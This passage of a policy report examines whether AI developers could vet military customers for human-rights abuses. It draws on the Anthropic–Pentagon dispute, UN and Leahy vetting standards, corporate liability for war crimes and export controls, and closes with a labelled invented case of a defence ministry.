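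These two positions are more compatible than Trump and Hegseth suggested. An elected government can decide how its forces fight while a company decides what to sell them, as long as each is free to refuse the other's terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had plenty of other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch, so the obvious result was a change of supplier. A government's right to decide on military operations doesn't justify ordering unrelated companies to boycott a firm that turned down a contract.

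The conflict is real when no other company can provide what the military needs, because a refusal then works as a veto. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act for that kind of problem. Using it to strip the safeguards from a model that its maker considers unsafe would be drastic, but consistent with the claim that the military needs the product. A blacklist would be inconsistent with that claim because it would take the product away.

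Anthropic's offer to grant exceptions by phone was the weakest part of its case. Approving exceptions case by case would have involved the company more closely in the operational decisions that it said belonged to the Department of Defense. A fixed limit, published in advance, lets the military choose another model before an operation starts.

### What the evidence says about the recipient

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI set limits based on a particular unit's human rights record. The Leahy laws would not impose such limits here, since they cover only foreign forces. Like the UN, a developer could still ask how a recipient has behaved, whether it punishes abuses, and what it does to prevent them.

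The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 concluded that American operations had killed 153 civilians and injured 243, all in three airstrikes in Yemen in April. The deadliest, on the port of Ras Isa, killed 80. The department said that it has a strong record of complying with the law of war and that its policies often protect civilians more than the law requires.

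These deaths do not prove that war crimes occurred, because an attack that kills civilians can be lawful if the target is military and the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The report does not explain why commanders thought attacking the port justified that many deaths, which an assessor would want to know. The units that investigated the three strikes did not interview witnesses or visit the sites, which the department said was because the area was contested. The department also decided not to pay the victims.

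The true total is probably higher, because Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen. Such assessments can take years. In the same report, the department acknowledged that an operation in Iraq in January 2018 had killed eight civilians.

The most serious disagreement is about American attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. Southern Command found that none of its operations in 2025 was likely to have caused civilian casualties, but Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* cites reports of nearly 200 civilians killed in unlawful boat strikes since late 2025. The department calls its targets narco-terrorists, and its count leaves out people it believes lost civilian protection by taking part in hostilities. If the people killed were ordinary criminal suspects, the strikes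 were extrajudicial killings, which are gross violations under both the UN policy and the Leahy laws.

The US Department of Defense adopted a plan in 2022 with more than 100 actions to reduce civilian harm, and by the end of 2024 it had hired more than 160 people to carry them out. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2026 that the department had not fully implemented any of the plan's objectives by the September 2025 deadline. The inspector general also concluded that the department lacked many of the staff and tools it needed to follow its own policy and meet the legal purposes of its civilian protection centre.

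The Just Security article comes from a staff member of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, the campaign group that published the Levine-Spound study of Congo. According to the article:

- staff for this work had fallen to about 10 per cent of their original number;
- the civilian protection centre had gone from nearly 40 people to seven;
- Central Command's civilian harm team had gone from about ten people to one, at a time when it was carrying out thousands of strikes in Iran;
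- Congress had provided $11.6 million for 2026, against an earlier departmental estimate that the plan needed $72.8 million.

The under secretary for policy, Elbridge Colby, disagreed that the department needed a plan to comply with the law. He argued that it already complied because it had named a senior official for civilian harm and its protection centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general rejected both arguments because the law also requires the official to oversee compliance with the policy and the centre to carry out specific tasks. Colby and the army secretary had asked Hegseth for permission to close the centre and rescind the policy, but the law requires both. Critics have questioned whether the current inspector general is independent of the administration, which makes such unfavourable findings more persuasive.

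Under the UN's method, this evidence would justify at least a medium rating for airstrikes by Central Command. A supplier could then ask for measures such as restoring the team that investigates civilian deaths. For the boat strikes, an assessor who thought the dead were civilians would have to give a high rating and refuse support, because the department does not accept that it has anything to correct. A model that schedules aircraft maintenance in Ohio would raise much less concern.

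The evidence is poorly suited to a Leahy-style check of individual units. The annual report lists the date and place of each strike in Yemen, but not the squadron that carried it out. A developer relying on public information could assess a regional command or the department's leadership, but it would rarely know enough to exclude one American unit and supply another.

### The school in Minab

An American airstrike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, and killed about 120 children. The day before, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, but the phase-out allowed the military to keep using it for up to six months.

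Admiral Bradley Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a Senate committee that the command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on Iranian hospitals and schools, although department policy required it to. Five days later he told a House committee that staff had reviewed the reports over the weekend and that only the Minab strike matched an American attack and American munitions. Just Security pointed out that this conclusion contradicted reports from independent groups. A weekend was also very little time to review nearly 40 strikes, especially for a team of about one person.

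During the war, the military used Claude inside Maven, a Palantir platform, to sort and analyse information. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that Central Command had used Claude in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". Claude may therefore have handled information about the school, but this doesn't establish that it did.

No public evidence shows whether Claude suggested the target, summarised an outdated file about it or had no part in the strike. Press reports citing American officials have blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Even if the reports about AI are right, they do not identify which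 of Maven's components people relied on.

When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a role in the strike, he said he did not know. This is believable, since Anthropic could not see the department's prompts. When reporters accused an Israeli unit of misusing Azure, Microsoft could at least search its own bills and emails. Anthropic would have to ask the department or Palantir, and the department had already cited one such question as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

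Anthropic's two bans would probably not have prevented the strike. The ban on fully autonomous warfare would not apply if, as Amodei has said, a human makes the final decision on such attacks, and the ban on surveillance protects only Americans. The department's staff cuts were more relevant. It had cut most of the staff whose work included mapping schools, hospitals and other civilian sites before an attack and challenging the assumptions behind a target. A developer that had assessed the department before the war could have learned of these cuts.

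## Human rights standards written for companies that supply armed forces

Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, the main international standard for companies, Anthropic should have asked whether the Department of Defense still had enough staff to protect civilians. American law does not appear to have required Anthropic to find this out. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in June 2011, and they apply to every company, whatever its size, sector or location. They create no new obligations in international law, so a company does not break a treaty or face a fine by ignoring them.

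The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights cover companies that sell to armies. *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector*, a 2022 note by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, counts cloud services and other software used with weapons as part of the arms sector. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) point out in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that the Principles also expect companies to respect international humanitarian law, including when they supply AI for military use.

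### Causing, contributing and being linked

What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved.

| Involvement | Example with an AI model | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| The company causes the harm | It unlawfully collects private messages to train a surveillance model | Stop, and provide a remedy |
| The company contributes to the harm | Its engineers adapt a model to find dissidents for a police unit with a record of torture | Stop contributing, use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm, and help provide a remedy |
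| The harm is linked to its product through a customer | An army uses an ordinary office licence to plan unlawful detentions | Use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm, with no duty to provide a remedy itself |

Most harm by a military customer will fall into the second or third row, and the boundary between them is vague. In 2017, the UN human rights office advised that a bank linked to a harm could come to contribute to it if the bank knew about the harm and, over time, took no reasonable steps to address it. The same reasoning fits a cloud company. If Microsoft really did not know what Unit 8200 was storing, it may at first have been only linked to the surveillance. That claim would have been much weaker if Microsoft had carried on after its own records supported the Guardian's report. A critic could also argue that Microsoft contributed from the start, because its engineers helped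 design the unit's part of Azure.

The Principles require companies to look for harm linked to their customers but do not prescribe a method. For defence companies, this includes the foreseeable uses of their products after delivery, according to Global NAPs, a website on national plans for business and human rights. The site quotes a 2021 Amnesty International report listing steps an arms company can take, including "vetting clients' past performance against human rights benchmarks", writing human rights terms into contracts, auditing customers and suspending sales. This list is the closest that guidance for companies comes to a Leahy check, but it is Amnesty's advice on how to apply the Principles, and it does not specify whether the client to vet is a country, a ministry or a battalion.

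### Using leverage and leaving

Under Principle 19, a company that has leverage over a customer should use it. If it has too little, it should try to get more, for example by offering the customer training or by working with other companies. *Appropriate action and the use of leverage*, a guide to this principle, adds that the more complex the situation, the stronger the case for independent expert advice.

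AI developers could gain a lot of leverage by acting together. The Department of Defense could replace Claude because other developers were willing to supply their models. If every developer had insisted on the same two bans, the department would have had far fewer options. A joint position would also strengthen the department's best objection, that a few companies would in effect be making law for the armed forces.

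If a company has no leverage and cannot get any, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm that leaving might do. The UN's policy for its own bodies is stricter, requiring them to suspend support if grave violations continue. The Principles allow a company to stay, but the longer the abuse goes on, the more the company should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the abuse. It should also be ready to accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences of staying.

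A company may find it harder to leave a relationship that is "crucial" to its business. The Principles call a relationship crucial if it provides a product or service that the company needs and cannot reasonably get elsewhere. A factory's only cobalt supplier would fit this definition, but an AI developer's military customer does not, because it provides mainly revenue. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that it had to keep serving an abusive army because the contract was crucial.

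Companies should be more careful in areas affected by conflict. Under Principle 23, they should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a legal compliance issue, and its commentary encourages them to consult independent experts. The Working Group has called for "heightened" due diligence there, which means studying the conflict itself as well as the company's effect on individuals. A developer selling to an army at war would need to know who is fighting, how each side treats civilians and how the model could change that.

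The Principles assume that governments will help with this. Principle 6 says that states should promote respect for human rights among the companies they buy from, including through contract terms. Principle 7 says that states should help companies in conflict areas identify risks, and should deny public support to a company that is involved in gross abuses and refuses to cooperate. The Principles give much less guidance on what happens when a government penalises a supplier for its restrictions, which was Anthropic's problem. When a company sells to its own defence ministry, the government that should encourage due diligence is also the customer being examined.

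### The UNIDIR framework

The Guiding Principles do not explain how to test a targeting model or assess an air force. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the UN human rights office want to provide more specific guidance through UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*. UNIDIR launched the framework in February 2026 at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain (UNIDIR, 2026).

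The launch started the drafting of the framework, which UNIDIR wrote "will be a set of voluntary principles and practical guidelines". heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that UN representatives at the summit had given the go-ahead to develop it. Because the framework had yet to be written, UNIDIR's description does not list duties for each stage of a model's life. It names the company decisions that matter, from system design, data practices and testing to maintenance and support after deployment. Those decisions mostly affect whether a model works safely, rather than who receives it.

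The description does not mention any check on a customer's human rights record. The final text could still include one, since UNIDIR intends to build on the Guiding Principles, which cover harm by customers. At a closed meeting before the launch, companies also discussed "misuse pathways", or ways someone could misuse their products.

The guidelines are voluntary, so a company that ignored the finished version would face no penalty from UNIDIR. Governments could give them some force by writing them into contracts. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) recommend that states publish clear expectations for suppliers of military AI. This could work well for testing and documentation, which a defence ministry has its own reasons to want, but the ministry has much less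 reason to require suppliers to investigate its soldiers.

UNIDIR names no company that has endorsed the framework. It lists Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as contributors, but states that contributing does not imply endorsement or a binding commitment. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) raises the danger that companies could shape the rules in their own interest. Microsoft, for example, has experience of cutting off a military unit, but it also has a commercial interest in how strict the guidelines are. Some other contributors chose to stay anonymous, which makes this danger harder to judge.

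Companies know things about their models that governments do not, so leaving companies out would not solve the problem. According to Joris and colleagues, the United States, Israel and most big technology companies took no active part in UN talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. The official sessions included little discussion of companies' responsibilities.

### When a supplier could be liable for a war crime

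A company's employees can go to prison for helping an army commit a war crime, whether or not the company has signed a voluntary code. They can also become lawful targets of attack. SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), by Laura Bruun and Marta Bo, treats criminal liability and targeting as separate questions under international humanitarian law.

Civilians lose their normal protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. An engineer who trained a general model a year before a war is very unlikely to meet that test, but one who adjusts a targeting system during an operation might. Bruun and Bo expect such work to become more common, because many AI products need constant monitoring and updates, and some militaries will not understand these products well enough to manage them alone.

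A data centre can become a lawful target if its use contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. In 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that also provided many civilian services. Being a lawful target does not make anyone a criminal, but it complicates due diligence because the engineers who work closely enough with a force to notice abuse are also the most likely to be in danger.

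Criminal liability depends largely on what a person knew. The commentary to Principle 17 of the Guiding Principles summarises the usual test for aiding a crime as "knowingly providing practical assistance or encouragement that has a substantial effect" on it. The person helping does not have to want the crime to happen. In the Zyklon B case of 1946, a British military court convicted the owner of a German pesticide firm and his deputy of supplying poison gas to concentration camps, knowing that the SS used it to kill people. The court acquitted a technician who had no influence over the sales.

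The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, sets a stricter test for ordinary aiding. The person must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which a company executive interested only in the fee could deny. A separate clause covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime while knowing that the group intends to commit it. Lawyers disagree about how far that clause applies to suppliers. *Contemporary accomplices?*, an October 2026 article on the Red Cross (ICRC) law blog, examines the question for providers of AI targeting systems.

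Under the knowledge test, a general awareness that an army has a poor record would probably not be enough to convict an AI developer's chief executive. A stronger case would need something like a decision to keep supplying a named unit after a credible report that it was using the model to select civilians to kill. Strikes based on a model's mistakes are harder to prosecute. A developer may know that its model misidentifies some people without knowing that any particular strike will be a crime, and the officer who trusted the model may have had no criminal intent.

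Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, call this an accountability "chasm". Their case study is the war in Gaza, including Israel's Lavender and Gospel targeting systems. Some lawyers want strict liability, under which prosecutors would not have to prove fault. Scharf and Bazzy would instead have judges adapt the existing rules on commanders and accessories. Their approach is fairer to an engineer who could not have foreseen a crime, but it leaves suppliers unsure of their liability until a court decides a case.

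The knowledge test also gives companies a reason not to investigate the forces they supply. If a developer investigates a unit, finds evidence of murder and keeps supplying it, prosecutors can use the company's own file, which would not exist if it had never investigated. The commentary to Principle 17 partly addresses this problem by stating that due diligence should help a company show that it took every reasonable step to avoid involvement in abuse, though it does not automatically protect the company from liability. Due diligence therefore helps a company in court only if the company acts on what it finds.

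The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies. States defeated a proposal to include companies during negotiations on the court's statute, according to *Of Code and Consequence*. Some national courts can try companies. In the case of the cement company Lafarge, which had paid armed groups in Syria, France's highest court ruled in 2021 that a company could face charges of complicity in crimes against humanity if it knew about the crimes and helped the perpetrators, even if it didn't share their aim.

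*Corporate Responsibility and Accountability in Armed Conflict* (Gauld, 2025) describes the case against two executives of the Swedish oil company Lundin, who went on trial in 2023 charged with aiding war crimes in an area of southern Sudan where the company had exploration rights. Prosecutors alleged that the executives had asked Sudan's government to secure the area while knowing, or not caring, that its forces would do so unlawfully. The alleged crimes were about two decades old when the trial began, so the threat of prosecution is a slow way to change how a company treats a customer. Gauld thought it unlikely that American courts would soon return to hearing many cases of this kind.

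### How far export licences reach

States control the arms trade mainly by requiring companies to obtain export licences. Under EU rules, a government must refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the equipment in serious violations of humanitarian law. The test therefore depends on the equipment. As the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights explained, a government can admit that an army commits war crimes and still approve a sale if it decides that this equipment is unlikely to be involved. The US Leahy laws would bar aid to the unit that committed the crimes, whatever the equipment.

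Outsiders can seldom challenge these decisions. The Working Group described a French ruling that courts could not review licensing because it was inseparable from foreign policy. Dutch and Spanish courts had rejected cases because the campaign groups that brought them were not directly affected.

General-purpose AI models often fall outside these controls. The Arms Trade Treaty requires states to control eight categories of conventional weapons and does not specifically mention dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries, has much longer control lists but is not legally binding.

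The EU's dual-use regulation comes closer to requiring due diligence. If an exporter's own checks show that a buyer intends to use unlisted surveillance technology for repression or serious human rights violations, the exporter must notify the authorities, who decide whether the export needs a licence. But the rule covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance, so it would probably not cover a language model that can sort customer complaints as easily as intercepted calls.

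In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download. It was meant to keep advanced AI from rival states, so it would not have required officials to ask whether a friendly army tortured prisoners. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. Other American controls still restrict sales to military users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

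An export licence does not replace a company's own human rights assessment. Global Rights Compliance (2025), a legal organisation, argues that companies should not "shield behind state export controls". This is sensible because a government may approve a sale for reasons that have nothing to do with human rights, such as keeping an ally or protecting jobs.

### The EU due diligence directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires large companies to look for and deal with human rights abuses. In 2022, the Working Group had expected the directive to apply clearly to the arms sector, but the final text covers little of what happens after a sale. It covers a company's own operations, subsidiaries and suppliers, but only those customers that distribute, transport or store products on the company's behalf. For weapons and dual-use products under export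 control, it excludes even those activities once a government has authorised the export.

The directive's duty to check business partners therefore does not cover an army that uses a model to choose targets. The developer's own work might still be covered. For example, if its engineers built a tool for unlawful surveillance, a regulator could treat that work as part of the company's own operations.

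In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed on amendments that narrowed the directive further. It will now apply to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in annual turnover, and to foreign companies with that much turnover inside the EU. They have until July 2029 to comply. The amendments also removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability, so victims will have to rely more on national law.

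Joris and colleagues argue that states should build rules for military AI on existing civilian ones, such as the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. These could be useful models, but neither can be extended to military AI by interpretation alone, because the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes and the convention does not cover national defence.

### What developers publish about military customers

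Because there are so few binding rules, whether anyone checks a military customer often depends on the developer's own policy. Microsoft, Google and Meta have all published commitments to the Guiding Principles, but these apply to the whole company and do not cover how staff decide whether an army is an acceptable customer.

OpenAI's July 2026 principles on national security partnerships contain the most specific published criteria, though they include no test for individual units. In 2024 Anthropic listed factors it would consider before relaxing its usage policy for a government agency, including the agency's legal authority, its safeguards against misuse and the strength of independent and democratic oversight. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership. Because that rule depends on ownership, it would exclude a harmless Chinese-owned firm but not an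 abusive army in another country.

A company may have criteria that it does not publish. Microsoft has not published the standard it uses in its pre-contract reviews, and the public learned that Google had assessed its customer for the Nimbus contract only from leaked documents.

Sweeping criticism of the industry is difficult to test. *Business & Human Rights in the Arms Trade (2026)*, a draft paper that covers AI and cloud companies as well as weapons makers, could not identify "a single company in the arms industry" that had met its human rights responsibilities. It also concluded that companies with strong standards for consumer products do not apply them to military work. Google's decision to provide Israel's military with AI tools that it had withheld from sensitive customers elsewhere supports that criticism. But some companies may refuse military customers without announcing it, and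 outsiders could not count those refusals.

Under Principle 21 of the Guiding Principles, companies whose work carries a risk of severe harm should report formally on how they deal with it, in enough detail for others to judge whether the response was adequate. They may still protect legitimate commercial secrets and people who might be in danger. A developer could therefore withhold the name of an intelligence unit or a witness, but it would struggle to justify secrecy about who decides whether to sell and what finding would stop a sale.

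## Could an AI company vet armed forces in the same way?

No developer has published as complete a procedure for vetting military customers as the UN's or the State Department's. In the three best-documented cases, the companies relied mainly on contract terms about how the customer could use the product, and their power to enforce those terms varied widely.

| | UN policy | Leahy laws | Microsoft and Israel | Google and Israel | Anthropic and the US |
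|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Real risk of grave violations | A past gross violation | Breach of a ban on mass surveillance | Breach of confidential "adjusted" terms | Use for either of two banned purposes |
| Evidence standard | Substantial grounds | Credible information | None published | None known | None published |
| What the assessor examines | Units, commanders and ministries | Units, and individuals picked for training | Use of particular services | The contract and likely uses | Use of the model |
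| Who decides | The UN body giving support | State Department or Pentagon | Company leaders, after a law firm's review | The head of Google Cloud | The company |
| Monitoring | Required throughout | Fresh vetting before new aid | The company's own records | "Very limited visibility" | No view of prompts on Pentagon systems |
| Cut-off | Required if violations continue after a warning | Required at once, with some exceptions | Some services for one unit | Disputed, and perhaps impossible | No off switch; it could withhold new models |
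| Route back | Measures that lower the risk | Remediation by the government | None published | None known | None beyond accepting the bans |
| Publicity | General reports; ratings usually secret | State Department names some units | Public statement; unit unnamed | Mostly leaks | Public statements and court filings |

The two public schemes look better in the table than in practice. For example, the law requires an immediate cut-off, but this can come very late when there is a backlog, as there is with more than 12 years of allegations against Israeli units. But only these schemes set out how a barred recipient can become eligible again, which gives the recipient a reason to change.

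### Past conduct and future risk

Officials applying the Leahy laws look at what a unit has done, while UN staff applying the HRDDP judge what a recipient may do next. Many units would fail both tests, because unpunished torture is strong evidence that more will follow, but the results can differ. A battalion whose government jailed its torturers last year might pass Leahy vetting but fail a UN assessment because it has new orders to shoot looters on sight. If a battalion's soldiers murdered one prisoner and nobody stood trial, it would fail Leahy vetting, but UN staff might still support it if the killing was isolated and the commander had left.

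A company would probably find the Leahy test easier to apply honestly, because a sales manager who wants a contract can always argue that a customer is improving but would have more trouble dismissing a well-documented killing.

The drawback is that the Leahy test stops very few recipients. In fiscal year 2024, US officials rejected only 96 of more than 227,000 cases, or about one in 2,400, according to Nepyork's *U.S. Reports Low Rejection Rate in FY 2024 Security Aid Vetting*. As in earlier years, the number who lost aid was probably higher because other cases were suspended. A developer has far fewer military customers than the State Department has cases, so it could apply both tests to each customer.

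### Existing proposals for vetting customers

Campaigners proposed vetting of this kind long before armies used large language models. In 2011, after reports that Western equipment had helped governments suppress the Arab Spring protests, the digital rights group EFF outlined a "Know Your Customer" process in *How Technology Companies Can Avoid Being "Repression's Little Helper"*. It then published a white paper, *Human Rights and Technology Sales* (Cohn, Timm and York, 2012).

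Under EFF's process, a named person at the company investigates each government customer before and during a sale. The investigator reads human rights reports, studies the country's surveillance laws and considers how the customer could abuse the product. They also check what the company's salespeople have said. EFF pointed to Cisco presentations that marketed the company as helping the Chinese government combat the Falun Gong religious movement.

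Under EFF's proposal, a company must refuse a sale if it can reasonably foresee that the product will facilitate abuse. Grounds for refusal include gross abuses committed with similar technology by the part of the government making the purchase, which is close to a Leahy check of a unit. They also include a customer's refusal to accept audits or contract terms on intended use. EFF also wanted outsiders to verify the process and companies to announce refused sales where possible. But the proposal has no way for customers that reform to become eligible again.

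The State Department published voluntary guidance in 2020 for American companies that sell products with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments. The guidance is most useful when a company doesn't need an export licence, according to Ropes & Gray's *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020).

Some later proposals deal with AI more directly. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that cloud companies verify who buys large amounts of computing power, partly to keep it from hostile militaries. These checks would identify a customer but not show whether it tortures people. Privacy International (2026) wants licences for military models to include binding data-protection rules that cover civilians.

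The advice most relevant to AI developers comes from the Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose members include technology companies and campaign groups. Its *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026) argues that companies should examine a government customer's human rights record because they may not see how the customer uses their services. The paper reports that member companies already carry out conflict assessments, but it does not say what finding would lead them to refuse a sale.

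### An invented example

The following ministry, its directorates and the company scheme are invented, as an illustration of how vetting could work.

An allied defence ministry wants a model to translate and summarise intercepted phone calls and messages. Two directorates would use it. The Border Directorate tracks smugglers and foreign troops. The Interior Directorate investigates armed groups at home and runs a detention centre. Over three years, UN investigators and two campaign groups have described the Interior Directorate's interrogators beating or electrocuting eleven detainees. The ministry denies this and has not investigated anyone.

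The model could help interrogators decide whom to arrest and what to make them confess. Something similar reportedly happened in Bahrain without AI. According to Common Dreams' *Surveillance Inc* (2012), officials who beat detainees also read transcripts of their messages, probably gathered with equipment from the German company Trovicor.

#### The Leahy and UN results

If the ministry paid with its own money, American officials would not apply the Leahy laws. If the United States paid, the reports would probably count as credible information. In that case, the Interior Directorate could not receive the model until the government took effective steps to bring the torturers to justice, but the Border Directorate would remain eligible.

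Much would depend on how officials defined the unit. If they barred only the interrogation section, the Interior Directorate's analysts could still use the model and pass their summaries to the interrogators. The statutes are also unclear on whether the Border Directorate could share its own summaries with the interrogators.

UN staff would probably rate the Interior Directorate high-risk, because the torture was repeated and nobody had tried to stop it. They might rate the Border Directorate medium-risk, because it might share intelligence with the interrogators.

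The ministry itself could also fail the UN test, because it has investigated nobody. A licence for the whole ministry could therefore fail, even if the ministry promised to exclude the Interior Directorate. The ministry could avoid this by starting a serious criminal investigation.

#### The company's assessment

In the illustrative scheme, the developer refuses to supply any unit credibly implicated in a gross violation that the unit's government has not remedied. The developer then rates the future risk of supplying the other units.

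A human rights officer who does not report to the sales department asks the ministry for the names of the units, commanders and analysts who would have accounts. The officer reads the public reports, hires a specialist who speaks the local language, and interviews two lawyers who have represented detainees. The officer also reads the company's sales correspondence and finds that the ministry had asked whether the model could add a detainee's case number to each summary. That request suggests someone plans to use the summaries in interrogations.

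The ministry gets three weeks to respond. It sends a general denial and no evidence of an investigation, so the company refuses the Interior Directorate. It rates the Border Directorate medium risk. The rating counts only danger to people, not to the company's reputation. ICoCA, which oversees a code of conduct for private security companies, makes the same distinction in its *Guidance on Human Rights Impact Assessments for Private Security Providers*.

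The developer would run the model on its own servers and offer these terms:

- Only 140 named Border Directorate analysts receive accounts, and nobody may share one.
- Analysts may send the Interior Directorate urgent warnings of an attack through a logged channel, but no other summaries.
- Every summary carries a code that identifies the account that produced it.
- The ministry reports changes of commander and any merger or renaming of the directorate.
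- A security-cleared reviewer from outside the company and the ministry inspects the logs every three months, and may tell the company whether the ministry broke the terms.
- The company may freeze new work after a credible allegation while leaving existing files readable.

The rule on mergers deals with an old weakness of unit vetting. Keith and Uppal's *Transparency in the Leahy Laws* describes how El Salvador disbanded a police unit in 2018 after documented killings, then moved several of its officers to a new unit that later received American support.

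#### A later allegation

For seven months, the company monitors account numbers, login times and the volume of work without reading the messages, and the reviewer finds no breach. In the eighth month, a defence lawyer sends the company a photograph of a printed summary. The lawyer says interrogators from the Interior Directorate showed the summary to a client and beat the client for denying its contents. The code on the page belongs to a Border Directorate analyst.

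This allegation identifies the product, the customer and the harm, which makes it much easier to investigate than a general claim that an army is misusing AI. The Global Network Initiative makes the same point about complaints to cloud companies. Within two days, the company freezes new summaries across the directorate, but it leaves existing files and the warning channel open because closing them could endanger civilians.

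The reviewer finds that the analyst sent the interrogators 31 summaries on a supervisor's orders. The transfers alone broke the contract, so the company does not have to prove that the beating took place. The ministry has two weeks to respond, and it defends the supervisor. The company then suspends the directorate's accounts, except those used for warnings, which it keeps open for 30 days so the ministry can arrange a replacement.

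Three months later the ministry removes the supervisor, sends the beating allegation to an independent prosecutor and disables the route the analyst used. After the reviewer tests the change, the company restores half the accounts for a trial period and then the rest. The Interior Directorate remains ineligible. To change that, the government would have to make real progress in prosecuting the torturers, not just run a training course.

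The scheme caught this breach because someone printed a page with the code on it and a lawyer obtained a photograph. An analyst who read the summary over the phone would have left no trace. If the company had expected from the start that the ministry would evade the rules, it should have given the Border Directorate a high rating and refused the sale.

### Obstacles with foreign customers

Unlike a government, a company has no embassies or intelligence service. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2019) objected to a draft of the State Department's guidance partly because many companies could not judge whether a foreign agency was likely to abuse a product, and it wanted the government to give them more help. The objection is fair for a small company, but a leading AI developer could easily pay for a team like the 15-post unit that vetted soldiers for the UN in Congo.

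Much of the evidence a company would need is public, as it is for UN assessors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the US export control agency, directs exporters to the State Department's country reports on human rights.

A company could also consult the State Department's list of barred units. By May 2025 the department had named 113, including Bangladesh's Rapid Action Battalion, which was notorious for extrajudicial killings. A listed unit should normally fail a company's check. But a unit's absence from the list is only weak evidence of a clean record. Former officials told Keith and Uppal that thousands of units were ineligible, and the newest list then available covered 2022. The department also does not have to list barred units in Egypt, Israel, Jordan and Ukraine. Where investigators cannot work in a country, a company should treat a unit's record as unknown.

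#### Use the company cannot see

Classified networks are a harder problem because even with good research before the sale, the company cannot see what happens afterwards. The best answer is probably a cleared reviewer, with a contract that states what the reviewer may tell the company. Otherwise the reviewer could be in the same position as Google's cleared employees in Israel. A short notice that the customer has broken a particular term would reveal few secrets. If a customer with a poor record won't allow even such a notice, the company should refuse the sale.

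When several units share a model, named accounts show who uses it but not who receives the results. Sales through contractors are even harder to track. EFF's proposal covers sales through intermediaries if the company knows, or should know, that a government is the final customer. A developer could require the contractor to keep a list of the units using the model, pass on the same terms to them and get approval before adding a unit. This would work for an office tool with user accounts, but it would work badly for a drone that an army can hand from one brigade to another.

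Contract terms can do little to control who uses a model once its weights can be downloaded. A developer can vet an army that asks for engineers or a custom version, but an army that already has the weights often needs neither. Checks by cloud companies would catch some users, but not those with their own data centres. The only reliable time for due diligence is before release, when the developer should assume that abusive forces will get the model and decide whether the benefits justify releasing it anyway.

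#### Competitors and commercial pressure

A company that pays its salespeople for closing deals will be tempted to approve bad customers. *When algorithms go to war* (PAX and Privacy International, 2026) says that technology companies have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines, and the changes at OpenAI and Google in 2024 and 2025 support that criticism. EFF proposed career consequences for staff who ignore the vetting process. A company could also pay the sales team the same bonus whether or not the human rights officer approves a customer.

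A refused customer may also buy from a rival. EFF answered that American companies already accept this disadvantage when they obey laws against bribing foreign officials. The comparison is useful as a moral argument but weak in practice, because prosecutors enforce those laws against every company they cover. A company that vets customers voluntarily has no such protection from competitors that don't. Its refusal would still keep its own engineers out of the abuse, and could delay the customer if the rival's model was worse. The company should not claim it has protected the detainees unless there is evidence that the customer did not get a model elsewhere.

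#### Sudden withdrawal

If a force depends on a model to detect attacks, switching the model off can get people killed. A developer could plan for this before the sale, as UN bodies are supposed to, by separating urgent functions from the rest and agreeing on a handover period. It should not promise to keep every function running, because then a unit could commit abuses without losing access to the model.

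#### A private company judging a state

Foreign governments may resent a private company, probably an American one, for judging their soldiers. They would have good reason to object if the company examined a poor country's police closely but approved a rich ally's air force with little scrutiny. The company's best reply, as in the Pentagon dispute, is that it is only deciding what it will sell. A mistaken refusal can still hurt a force that did nothing wrong. The company should publish its criteria, apply them equally to its home country's allies, let the affected government respond, and have disputed decisions reviewed by someone who didn't make them.

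### Obstacles with the home government

A developer usually knows more about its own country's forces than about foreign ones, because it can read local court cases, inspectors' reports and parliamentary hearings. But that knowledge is harder to act on, because a foreign ministry can cancel a contract, while the home government can also blacklist the company, as the Anthropic dispute showed.

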